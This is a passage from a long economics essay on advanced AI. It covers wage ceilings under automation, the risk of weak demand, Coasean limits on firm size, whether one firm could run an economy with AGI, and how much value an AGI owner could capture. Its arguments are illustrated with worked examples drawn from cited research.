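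Scarce land need not push wages down if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek's condition, when all technical progress goes into machines and land's share of income is constant, is that the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers must be less than one divided by land's share. That limit is a loose 20 if land's share is 5%, but falls to 5 if the share is 20%.

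All of this describes an economy after the change, and wages would probably rise first. While some tasks still need people, workers move into them, and each worker complements more and more machines. Trammell and Korinek regard this initial rise as robust, and cite a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages climb and then drop to a low level as machines take over the last tasks. The size of any later fall depends on numbers that can't be determined from today's data.

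### Wages tied to the cost of compute

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic, derives a ceiling on wages from two assumptions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and compute eventually takes part in all of it. A worker is then worth the compute that he or she saves:

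highest wage = output per unit of compute × compute needed to do the worker's job

Suppose that replacing a book-keeper takes two chips, and that each chip could produce $15,000 a year in another use. The book-keeper can then earn at most $30,000. If better software does the book-keeping on one chip and nothing else changes, the ceiling drops to $15,000. If the software instead doubles what a chip can do at every job, each chip could produce $30,000 elsewhere, and the ceiling stays at $30,000.

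People may keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. They earn less than the wage ceiling, because automating their work would be profitable at a higher wage. Restrepo applies this even to therapists, assuming that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch.

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI but then stop growing. Output keeps growing with compute, so nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the compute. How fast this happens depends partly on how much computing a brain does, and estimates differ a thousandfold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers if a brain performs 10^15 operations a second and AI software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, machines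 would match the world's 3.6 billion workers in seven years, when labour's share of income could be at most 50%. Between five and six years later, it could be at most 1%. If a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, both dates come about eight years later.

The result that wages hold up depends on each extra chip adding as much output as the last. If land or electricity ran short, each extra chip would add less, and the ceiling on wages would fall.

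### The missing customers

If workers earned very little, it is hard to see who would buy the output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses a parable that Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

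The usual reply is that output equals income. Every dollar of value added goes to someone as wages, profit, interest, rent or tax, so a world that produced $240 trillion would have $240 trillion of income, exactly enough to buy everything it made.

This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because output equals income at any level of output. The two were equal in 1933, when the United States produced about a quarter less than in 1929. On the island, the owners receive 200 units and eat 200 units, so the accounts balance even though the machines stand idle and the workers starve.

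Saving also always equals investment in the accounts. If a factory makes 1,000 ovens and sells 900, statisticians count the unsold 100 as investment in inventory. But the factory didn't plan to keep them, and it will probably make fewer next month. Output falls when people plan to save more than firms plan to invest. Lower prices and interest rates normally close the gap, but many prices adjust slowly, and interest rates can't go far below zero while people can hold cash.

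Automation could widen the gap by moving income from people who spend it to people who save it. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, the average is 62 cents. People also spend a fixed 38 whatever their income, so

output = 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100

Then AI cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Average spending per dollar of income falls to 23.5 cents, and fixed spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output becomes 40/(1 − 0.235), or 52, a fall of nearly 48%. In a version where firms also invest, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100, compared with 15% before. If they can't find that many profitable projects, output drops to about 37.

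The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If lower prices doubled people's fixed spending, output would hardly fall. With fixed spending of 40, any labour share below 57% reduces output, yet the US economy has grown over recent decades while its labour share fell. The version in which output drops by half also has no investment, so whatever the owners save is lost from demand.

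Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely. He expects automation to be gradual, people to find new things to want, and governments to act long before output halved. Machines that earned back their cost in a year would also give savers a strong reason to invest. A shortage of demand is more plausible if AI is just good enough to replace people and creates few new opportunities.

A single firm has little reason to worry that its layoffs will reduce demand. *The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* models identical firms that sell to one another's workers. If there are 100 firms, one that dismisses a worker keeps all of the saved wages but bears only a hundredth of the lost sales, so they may all automate more than is good for them as a group. The basic model overstates the problem because it assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's product.

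### Where a dollar of AI revenue goes

Suppose a chipmaker pays an AI firm a dollar for design work. The AI firm might pay 45 cents for compute and power and 3 cents in wages, and keep 52 cents as profit. Its suppliers divide their 45 cents similarly. By the end of the chain, the whole dollar has become somebody's income, say 5 cents of wages and 95 cents of profit and rent.

If workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 10%, people consume 14 cents of the dollar. The other 86 cents is saved and, if investors find uses for it, pays for chips, robots and power stations. The companies that build those things use the money to buy more AI work, and it becomes income again.

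At this rate, a world that produced $240 trillion would make only $34 trillion of goods and services for people to consume. People now consume about three-quarters of world output, or $90 trillion, counting what governments provide. Output could therefore double while consumption fell by more than 60%. If the economy then grew 40% a year, consumption would pass $90 trillion again after about three years, though most of that consumption might go to the owners.

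The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Imas and Trammell in June 2026, described such a machine economy as a "closed loop". It is strange but not impossible. Owners might build machines so that they can consume more later, or because they enjoy being richer than their rivals. Trammell thinks two people competing to own the most capital could in principle be enough to push capital's share of income towards 100%.

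The loop depends on owners continuing to invest. If they began to doubt that the machines would ever produce anything they wanted, they would stop building, and 86 cents of every dollar of demand would be at risk. A slump in such an economy would be more likely to start because investors cut back than because workers couldn't afford to shop.

### Growth without workers' savings

Low wages could also cause the opposite problem, too little saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people's savings from their wages maintain the capital stock. When automation cuts their wages, they save less, the capital stock shrinks, and later generations end up poorer despite better technology.

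Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation stops needing workers' savings. They call this point breakaway, and it comes when

saving from capital and AI income ≥ cost of maintaining the machines + cost of automating more tasks

Their October 2026 draft has no real-world estimates, but rough figures show how the condition works. Owners now receive about $56 trillion a year. If they saved 45% of that, they would have $25 trillion. Replacing 5% of a capital stock worth $360 trillion takes $18 trillion, leaving $7 trillion for further automation. If the labour share fell to 20% and output didn't change, the same calculation would leave $25 trillion.

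A shift of income to owners helps pay for more automation, even if output doesn't grow. Edhan and Hellman show that this process can sustain itself even when automating another task lowers output slightly. But it can stall if owners' savings don't keep up with the rising cost of automation. In their benchmark, automating another percentage point of tasks costs ten times as much when only a tenth of tasks are left as it did at the start.

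Breakaway could be good or bad for workers. More artificial labour raises people's total pay if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour is below one divided by capital's share of income, and lowers it if the elasticity is higher. With a capital share of a third, the threshold is 3, which is much stricter than Trammell and Korinek's limit of 20 but has the same form. Edhan and Hellman hold ordinary capital fixed when they add artificial workers, so buildings and equipment limit production in their model as land does in Trammell and Korinek's. If firms built more of both, wages would be less likely to fall.

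Average pay in the remaining jobs can stay steady even as total pay collapses. Suppose a job has ten essential tasks, and a person keeps it until machines can do all ten. If machines can do 90% of tasks, spread at random across jobs, 65% of such jobs still need a person. If they can do 99%, only 10% do. From then on, jobs and total pay shrink at about the same rate, so average pay per job needn't fall, even though fewer people have jobs.

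The breakaway condition does not settle the demand objection, because it shows whether owners could pay for more machines out of their own income but not whether they would want to.

### A model in which consumption halves

Consumption can also fall in a model where every market clears. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models firms that decide how far to automate and households that differ in skill and wealth and can't insure themselves against losing their skills. The figures compare the long-run outcome with that of an economy that doesn't automate.

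| | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |

In the adverse scenario, automation makes existing equipment obsolete so quickly that replacing it takes about 35% of output, compared with 11% without automation. That is a large part of why consumption falls more than output. Low-skilled workers' pay drops 78% and high-skilled workers' pay rises 42%. Firms automate anyway, because each one gains from it at the going wages and prices.

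Bayraktar chose these assumptions as a stress test, and the result is sensitive to them. The adverse scenario assumes that automation pushes people from high-skilled into low-skilled work. If the same amount of automation instead helps people move up, consumption is nearly twice as high, though still 7% lower than without automation. Even in the productivity-led scenario, low-skilled people with little wealth consume 17% less than without automation.

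Bayraktar also estimates that a dollar of AI profits, once it shows up in share prices, adds only about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. Bayraktar assumes that the richest tenth of Americans, who own 87% of shares, spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and that everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The estimate is weak evidence that AI profits would go unspent, because it measures spending out of wealth, not income. If a dollar of shares earns 4 cents a year, spending 1.6 cents means spending 40% of the income.

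### Would people still pay for people?

Workers might keep a large share of income if customers wanted a person to do the work. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why paid work would survive: this preference, comparative advantage, and the moral character of some tasks.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where human presence is part of what people buy. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts. He says these sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. As people get richer, they tend to buy different things rather than more of the same. In one study he cites, this effect accounts for over 75% of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services.

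Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made by AI. He argues that a taste for exclusive things is hard to satisfy, because it depends on having what others lack. Rich owners who had all the goods they wanted would therefore keep paying people, which would help prevent a collapse in demand.

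The experiment is good evidence of a preference for human work, but art is an unusually favourable case. Many of those 50 million people may be employed mainly because machines can't yet do their jobs. In the interview with Patel, Imas said economists lack data on how much more customers would pay to keep a person involved.

Trammell sets out the strongest argument for a high labour share in an essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), before arguing against it. Suppose that people's satisfaction is

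u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services, which stays at 1. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people tire of them as they get more. Labour's share of spending is 12% when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People can therefore spend nearly all their money on human services, such as concerts, even when machines are immensely productive.

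Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep creating new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. The arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6%. AI that could invent and make new products would continue the pattern.

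Human services also take up the customer's time. Even a free concert takes an evening, and machine-made entertainment may become so good that few people would give up an evening of it to attend. Some other machine-made things, such as extra years of life or weapons that have to be better than a rival's, may never become plentiful enough to lose their appeal.

Imas answers that he is asking which industries will employ people as goods get cheaper, not what happens to the labour share in the very long run. He points out that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and cooking. Trammell replies under the essay that such comparisons hold the range of goods fixed. For centuries the rich have bought more human services than the poor, and average incomes have risen enormously, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending.

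Trammell's essay for Forethought makes the better case about the labour share, since Imas's evidence leaves out goods that nobody has invented yet. But a small labour share needn't mean low pay. If people earned 1% of an output a hundred times today's, the average would be $33,000 a year. Trammell also considers that a few star entertainers might collect most of that income, in which case most people would earn much less than the average. Everyone else would need other income, such as dividends or government payments, to buy what the machines made.

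## Whether one firm could contain an economy

The thought experiment gives one firm control of the AI system but leaves open what else that firm would own. It might own only data centres and rent AI workers to every bakery, bank and steel mill in the world, or it might own those businesses as well. Even today's largest companies have yearly sales equal to less than 1% of world GDP. Economists have several explanations for why firms stop growing, and capable AI would undermine part of each.

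### Coase on the size of firms

The British economist Ronald Coase came to the question as a student in the early 1930s. Lenin had said that Russia would run its economy as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this was impossible. Yet some Western factories were extremely large, and managers planned their work, as Coase recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991).

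*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A bakery that hires a new driver for every delivery has to find out the going rate, agree terms, check that the bread arrived and settle any dispute. If it employs a driver, it makes one contract and then tells the driver where to go. Coase argued that a firm expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying in the market or leaving the job to another firm. Internal costs may rise as the firm grows because managers have more to organize and make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. Staff may also cost more, since some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one.

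Suppose the first transaction a firm takes in-house costs $1 to organize, the second $2 and so on, while each market transaction costs $100 in searching, haggling and checking. The firm stops at 100 transactions, because the next would be cheaper on the market. If AI cuts the in-house costs by 90%, the firm stops at 1,000 instead. But if AI also cuts the market cost to $10, the limit returns to 100, and if the market cost falls to $1, the limit drops to 10. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which costs it reduced more.

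Copying managers could have a more drastic effect. A firm's inside costs rise with its size largely because good managers are scarce and can attend to only so much. If a firm can copy its best manager for the price of some compute, the millionth transaction might cost no more to organize than the first. With a constant inside cost of $1 per transaction, a firm would take over every transaction if the market cost were $1.01 and none if it were 99 cents. Some costs would still rise with size. AI workers may not mind working for a giant firm, but a firm that tries to buy half the world's copper will drive up its price.

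### Why it matters who owns the ovens

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a different theory in papers published in 1986 and 1990. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it when the contract doesn't specify. This gives the owner bargaining power, which affects who is willing to invest.

Suppose a baker could spend $60,000 learning to make a new bread from one mill's flour, and the bread would bring in $100,000. If the mill owns the ovens, it can shut the baker out, so they split the money equally. The baker gets $50,000, which doesn't cover the cost of learning. A baker who owned the ovens could use the same skill with other flour and make $40,000 alone. The two would then split only the remaining $60,000, so the baker would get $70,000, which is more than the cost of learning.

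After a merger, therefore, someone who loses ownership may stop making useful investments. This problem disappears if the baker is an AI that belongs to the mill and reliably does what its owner wants. It would remain for anyone outside the firm. For example, a chemical company might refuse to build a plant that could serve only one giant customer, for fear that the customer would later demand a lower price.

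### Knowledge and planning

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that the facts a planner needs exist only in scattered pieces and can never all be available to one mind. For example, a depot worker knows that a lorry is leaving half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. This information may be useless by the time it reaches a planning office, if it ever does.

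AI could help by recording such knowledge and by making sense of much more of it at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, build both effects into the property-rights theory. In their model, headquarters can own the assets that local managers use, such as the cafés in a chain. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

m > (N/K) × (1 + a × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

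Here N is the number of cafés, K is the number that headquarters can coordinate, m is the factor by which coordination raises the payoff to a manager's effort, and a is the fraction of the uncoordinated payoff that a manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and a is 0.1. If headquarters can coordinate only 25 of them, m must exceed 4.4. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, m need only exceed 1.1. The formula applies only once headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If that knowledge can't be transferred, the model favours local ownership.

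Companies have already used ordinary computers to centralize some decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. These examples are good evidence that headquarters can run shops from a distance. They are weaker evidence that one firm could run an economy, because Walmart still buys most of what it sells from other companies.

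Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly, and signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait for an answer from Earth, because a signal can take more than 20 minutes each way. But a local decision doesn't require a separate owner. The same firm could own the rover, the control room and a million copies of the AI that each make their own decisions. Knowledge that people have reason to hide is a bigger obstacle, since a better computer won't make a supplier reveal to a buyer the lowest price it would accept.

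Ludwig von Mises made an older argument against planning that is harder to answer with computing power. A firm that owned every steel mill and every factory that used steel would never buy or sell steel, so steel would have no market price. The firm could tell from its sales to consumers whether it was making money overall, but it could less easily tell whether it was wasting money on making steel. It could let its departments bid against one another, or have an AI calculate internal prices. Neither would be as good a check as an independent company that tried another way of making steel and succeeded.

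### AI makes markets cheaper too

AI agents could do much of the work that makes markets expensive to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to search, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. A bakery's agent could ask 200 mills for quotes every morning, so the bakery would have less reason to own a mill. The researchers predict that the boundary between what firms make and what they buy will shift, but they don't say that firms will get smaller.

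There are reasons not to expect perfect markets. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers will get too many applications to handle. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences have largely persisted.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that knowledge can also move away from headquarters. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing, supply chains and forecasting demand. If AI gives a local owner the same skills, the owner may not need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it.

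His argument depends on AI being widely available. He expects it to be, as personal computers and the internet were, but a single owner could keep the system private and have abilities that nobody else had. Selling the system's services would instead give small firms many of the abilities of large ones.

### Training once and running many copies

A bakery has to train each new baker, but an AI firm can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this lets output rise more than in proportion to compute. The argument has two premises. Twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. And a firm can get the same work from a less thoroughly trained model by spending more compute on running it. Together they imply

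output ∝ I × T^c

where T is the compute spent on training and I is the compute spent on running the model. Cutting T by a factor of ten can be made up by raising I by a factor of 10^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. If c is 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold.

In the thought experiment, rivals who each train their own model therefore waste a great deal of compute. The table compares their combined output with that of a single firm that had all their compute.

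| Number of equal rivals | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 56% | 32% | 10% |

Such returns can't continue for ever. Epoch AI notes that training compute and running compute can usually replace each other only over a few powers of ten. Increasing returns can outlast that range if both kinds of compute grow together, but each task still needs some minimum amount of compute. If a model uses a trillion operations to produce a word and c is 1, thirteen tenfold increases in training would bring this below one operation, which is impossible. The argument also leaves out falling prices. And if ovens are scarce, four times as much AI work won't produce four times as much bread.

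In an economy where AI makes its own chips, a lead in compute could grow quickly. In Epoch AI's example, half the chips are used for training and half for making more chips, chips never wear out, and the parameter c is 1. If the unit of time is a year, the stock of chips takes 27 months to grow tenfold, seven more months to grow tenfold again, and just over two months to do so a third time. A rival that began with half the leader's chips and half its training would have only 13% as many chips after the first 27 months, whereas it would still have half as many if both stocks grew exponentially at the same rate.

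These are strong reasons for one firm to train the model but much weaker reasons for it to own bakeries, because customers who rent the model also help pay for training it.

### Companies run by AI

Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The copies review code, answer customers and negotiate contracts, and a central AI absorbs what they learn. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for that central AI, because one good decision could be worth billions. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

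These advantages match Coase's reasons for the limits on firms quite closely. Copies make management abundant, and shared memory reduces the mistakes made when one department doesn't know what another is doing. But copies also share blind spots. Ten copies of one manager planning for next year could all miss that customers are losing interest in a product, while one of ten independent firms might notice.

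Patel doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable. He argues that a company's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide, and that a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. He also expects the knowledge gap between managers and shareholders to widen, with AI managers knowing everything about the company and shareholders almost nothing. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

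Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how AI company leaders think about AGI, expects companies run entirely by AIs to drive companies that rely on human decisions out of business. He starts from the brain's power use of 20 watts, which comes to about $18 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. An AI that matched a $100-an-hour professional and worked around the clock would do $876,000 of work a year at today's wages. Today's chips use far more power than a brain, and wages would not stay the same, but human managers would struggle to compete even if the AI cost hundreds of times that $18 to run.

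The change could still come in stages. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 as unsuccessful gimmicks, and many later firms keep human boards above automated management. Shulman's argument also doesn't require a single firm to win. If every company can rent the same AI managers, human-run companies may disappear while the number of companies stays high.

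### Selling the system or using it

The AI system's owner would have to choose between selling AI services to other firms and competing with them. Suppose an industry has sales of $100 billion. It spends $30 billion on supplies, $50 billion on wages and $10 billion on replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $10 billion in profit. Its buildings and equipment are worth $100 billion. The AI system can do work that the industry now pays $30 billion in wages for, at a running cost of $1 billion.

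If the owner charges its customers half of the wages it saves them, it takes in $15 billion and keeps $14 billion, though what it could charge depends on competition. If it buys the whole industry instead, it gets the $29 billion saving plus the existing $10 billion profit, but $10 billion of that goes to investors who want 10% a year on the $100 billion of buildings and equipment, leaving $29 billion.

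| | Sells AI services | Takes over the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Data centres, power and customers who trust it | The same, plus land, factories, licences and suppliers |
| Gain per year | $14 billion | $29 billion, if prices don't change |
| Value added per year | $14 billion | $69 billion |
| Likely opponents | Customers afraid of depending on it | Existing firms, licensing bodies and competition authorities |

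Taking over the industry looks twice as profitable, but a 15% fall in the industry's prices would eliminate the difference. A firm that entered by building new factories would probably cause such a fall, because the old factories would still be there. Taking over the industry also makes the owner's value added nearly five times as large, although the AI does the same work in both cases. By that measure, the owner could therefore come much closer to out-producing the world just by buying other businesses.

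A firm can also expand much faster by selling to other industries than by taking them over. With enough data centres, it can serve thousands of industries at once. To take over all of them, it would need control of capital worth about $360 trillion, or twelve years of the world's saving. It could pay with its own shares, but then the previous owners would own a large part of the firm.

Laws would slow it down too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control, limits on pooling data and rules that require a licensed doctor or pilot. Shulman thinks some governments would make room for AI-run industry because the gains would be so large, and gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. That would give the factories a place to operate, but other countries could still refuse to buy their products.

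An AI company may find it hard to sell to firms it is preparing to compete with. A bank, for example, might refuse to send its loan records to a supplier that plans to open a bank. Netflix, however, rents computing from Amazon even though Amazon runs a rival video service. Customers accept such arrangements more easily when they can switch to another supplier, which they couldn't do if there were only one economy-sized AI system.

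A firm could also start by selling AI services for cash, then spend the cash on materials and human labour to build robots and factories that eventually build more of themselves. Once they did, the firm would hardly need its customers' money. Until then, it would depend on companies such as ASML, the Dutch supplier of machines for printing the most advanced chips, which could demand a share of the gains. Even at 40% growth a year, an AI sector that produced $1.2 trillion would take more than a decade to match today's world economy, which would give suppliers and governments plenty of time to react.

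### One leader or many

In late 2008, Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, over whether a single project could pull ahead of everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each advance helps others make the next. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before others caught up.

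Much of the disagreement in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues was about trade. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky considers a group whose factories can make nearly everything it needs, including more factories. Such a group wouldn't have to trade, so its advances needn't spread to anyone else. Hanson answered in "Dreams of Autarky" that people have long overestimated how self-sufficient a small group can be. Modern production relies on a vast number of specialists, and he expected the same of new technologies.

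The evidence so far favors Hanson. Customers move between Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither can make its own chips without a long chain of suppliers. But this evidence comes from a period when AI companies need outside money, human researchers and other firms' factories, and Yudkowsky's argument is about a firm that no longer needs them.

Whether advances stay inside the firm also depends on what it sells. Rivals can train a smaller model on a better model's answers (distillation), so every sale helps competitors somewhat. If the owner sells freely, it earns money quickly and growth probably spreads across many firms, much as Hanson expected. If it keeps the system to itself, it protects its lead but gives up its easiest income and has to pay for the next generation of chips some other way.

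## How much of the value the owner could keep

Whether the owner sells the system's services or uses them to run businesses, its income depends on the capture rate, the fraction of the value the system creates that the owner keeps as profit. That value is what the services are worth to users minus the cost of providing them. Users gain what the services are worth to them minus the price, and the seller gains the price minus the cost. Sellers of extremely useful things often keep almost none of the value they create.

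### A town that lives on bread

A hypothetical town has 1,000 people who eat only bread. Each would pay up to $20 for the first loaf of the day, $3 for a second and nothing for a third. A loaf costs $2 to make, including an ordinary return on the ovens. Two loaves are therefore worth $19 more to each person than they cost to make, so the bakeries could create $19,000 of value a day.

When a town has ten bakeries with ovens to spare, a baker who charges $3 loses customers to one who charges $2.50, and the price falls to about $2. People pay $4 a day for bread worth $23 to them. Although the town would starve without the bakers, they make no profit beyond the ordinary return, so their capture rate is zero.

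A bakery with no competitors would charge $20. It would sell 1,000 loaves for a profit of $18,000, whereas at $3 it would sell 2,000 loaves for a profit of only $2,000. At $20 it would keep all the value it created, but nobody would buy a second loaf, so the other $1,000 of value would not be created.

Bread can also be expensive when there are plenty of bakers, if they are short of something they all need. Suppose the town's ovens can bake only 900 loaves a day. Customers bid the price up to $20, and each loaf sells for $18 more than it costs to make. That $18 is rent, and it goes to whoever owns the ovens. A baker who leases an oven has to pay the $18 to its owner, because another baker would if he didn't. AI firms that rent their chips are in much the same position.

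### Nordhaus's 2 percent

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits above the normal return on capital to see how much of each improvement firms kept and how much reached buyers as lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, and that these extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

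For example, suppose an invention saves the economy $100 a year forever. The inventor earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,100 today and the inventor's profits about $24, or 2.2% of that.

If a system created $120 trillion of value a year, 2.2% of it would be $2.6 trillion, about 40 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The owner could therefore keep a tiny share of the value and still be the most profitable firm in history.

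The 2.2% is an average over a whole economy, including a few very successful firms and others that lost money on their inventions. It also leaves out inventors' wages. The assumption that extra profits shrink by 20% a year is a judgement, and if they shrank by only 5%, the capture rate in the example would double to 4.5%. More importantly, no single American firm in those years controlled something that could do everyone else's work. Nordhaus's figure is a sensible starting point for an AI firm with close competitors, but it has little bearing on a monopolist.

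### Why AGI might earn its makers little

An argument from November 2025 concludes that AI companies would make hardly any profit from AGI, even if it transformed the economy. It has four premises:

1. AI systems become good enough at research to improve themselves.
2. Given enough time and compute, self-improvement leads to software that performs about equally well, wherever each firm started.
3. The firms use similar chips from the same few suppliers and train on much the same data.
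4. Customers then have no reason to prefer one system to another, so the firms undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of running it.

AGI would be like the bread in the town with ten bakeries. Farmers and water companies also supply things nobody can live without, and most of them earn ordinary returns.

The weakest premise is that lagging firms will catch up with the leader. They will if AI software has some limit, because the leader slows down as it gets close. If each improvement instead speeds up the next, a firm six months behind could fall further behind for years. Even the argument's proponents accept that catching up might take a long time and cost a great deal.

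A temporary lead could also be very valuable. OpenAI's market value was about $500 billion when the argument appeared, and a firm with profits of $10 trillion a year would earn that much in 18 days. But customers can't rebuild their businesses in 18 days. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei supposed that on a slow path revenue might take two years to go from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions, even after AI became as capable as a "country of geniuses". On that path, a firm with a six-month lead would lose it before revenue reached the trillions.

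Leads in AI have been short so far. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

Anthropic seems to regard self-improvement as a condition of staying in business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan that relies on self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. This fits the first premise. It is also consistent with the conclusion, because a firm can need self-improvement to survive and still not profit from it if its rivals have it too.

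The premise about shared hardware is already false in one important case. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models on them and rents computing to competitors. One of them, Anthropic, has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Google earns this money from chips and not from AGI, but the distinction makes no difference to its shareholders, and the owner in the thought experiment could make its own chips too.

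Data is a more modest advantage. Millions of people correct an AI assistant's work every day, and the firm that runs the assistant can train on those corrections. That might let the firm earn lasting profits from specialized models. But a system that can improve itself may learn mostly from its own experiments, which would make users' corrections matter less.

Customers might also stay out of habit, or because moving is expensive. PitchBook thinks switching costs outlast any lead on benchmarks, since large customers build a supplier's models into their own systems. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers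 leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year commitments. Growth in spending during a boom is weak evidence of what customers would do if a rival offered the same thing for half the price. A capable AI could also do most of the work of moving them.

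A firm can keep its methods secret, and it can protect them better by also keeping its best system to itself, but it would then give up its easiest income. Secrets also tend to leak when researchers change jobs. Patel told Amodei that few technologies seem to spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms.

### Amodei's industry of three or four firms

In that interview, Amodei argues that AI firms could make a profit even if none of them stayed ahead. He thinks AI will be an industry with three or four large firms, like cloud computing, because entering it takes enormous amounts of money and unusual skill. A newcomer with $100 billion would have to match everything the existing firms do, and its entry would lower the profits it hoped to earn. He says margins in such industries are "not astronomical, but they're not zero". He also expects AI models to differ from one another more than cloud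 services do.

He was referring to a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. Suppose that demand for AI work falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that the work would create $120 trillion of value a year if it sold at its running cost. With n equal firms, the industry's capture rate is

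2/(n + 2)

| Market | Value created | Profit of all firms | Profit per firm | Industry's capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, charging each buyer the maximum | $120 trillion | $120 trillion | $120 trillion | 100% |
| One firm, one price | $90 trillion | $60 trillion | $60 trillion | 67% |
| Three equal firms | $112 trillion | $45 trillion | $15 trillion | 40% |
| Ten equal firms | $119 trillion | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | 17% |
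| Full competition | $120 trillion | none | none | 0% |

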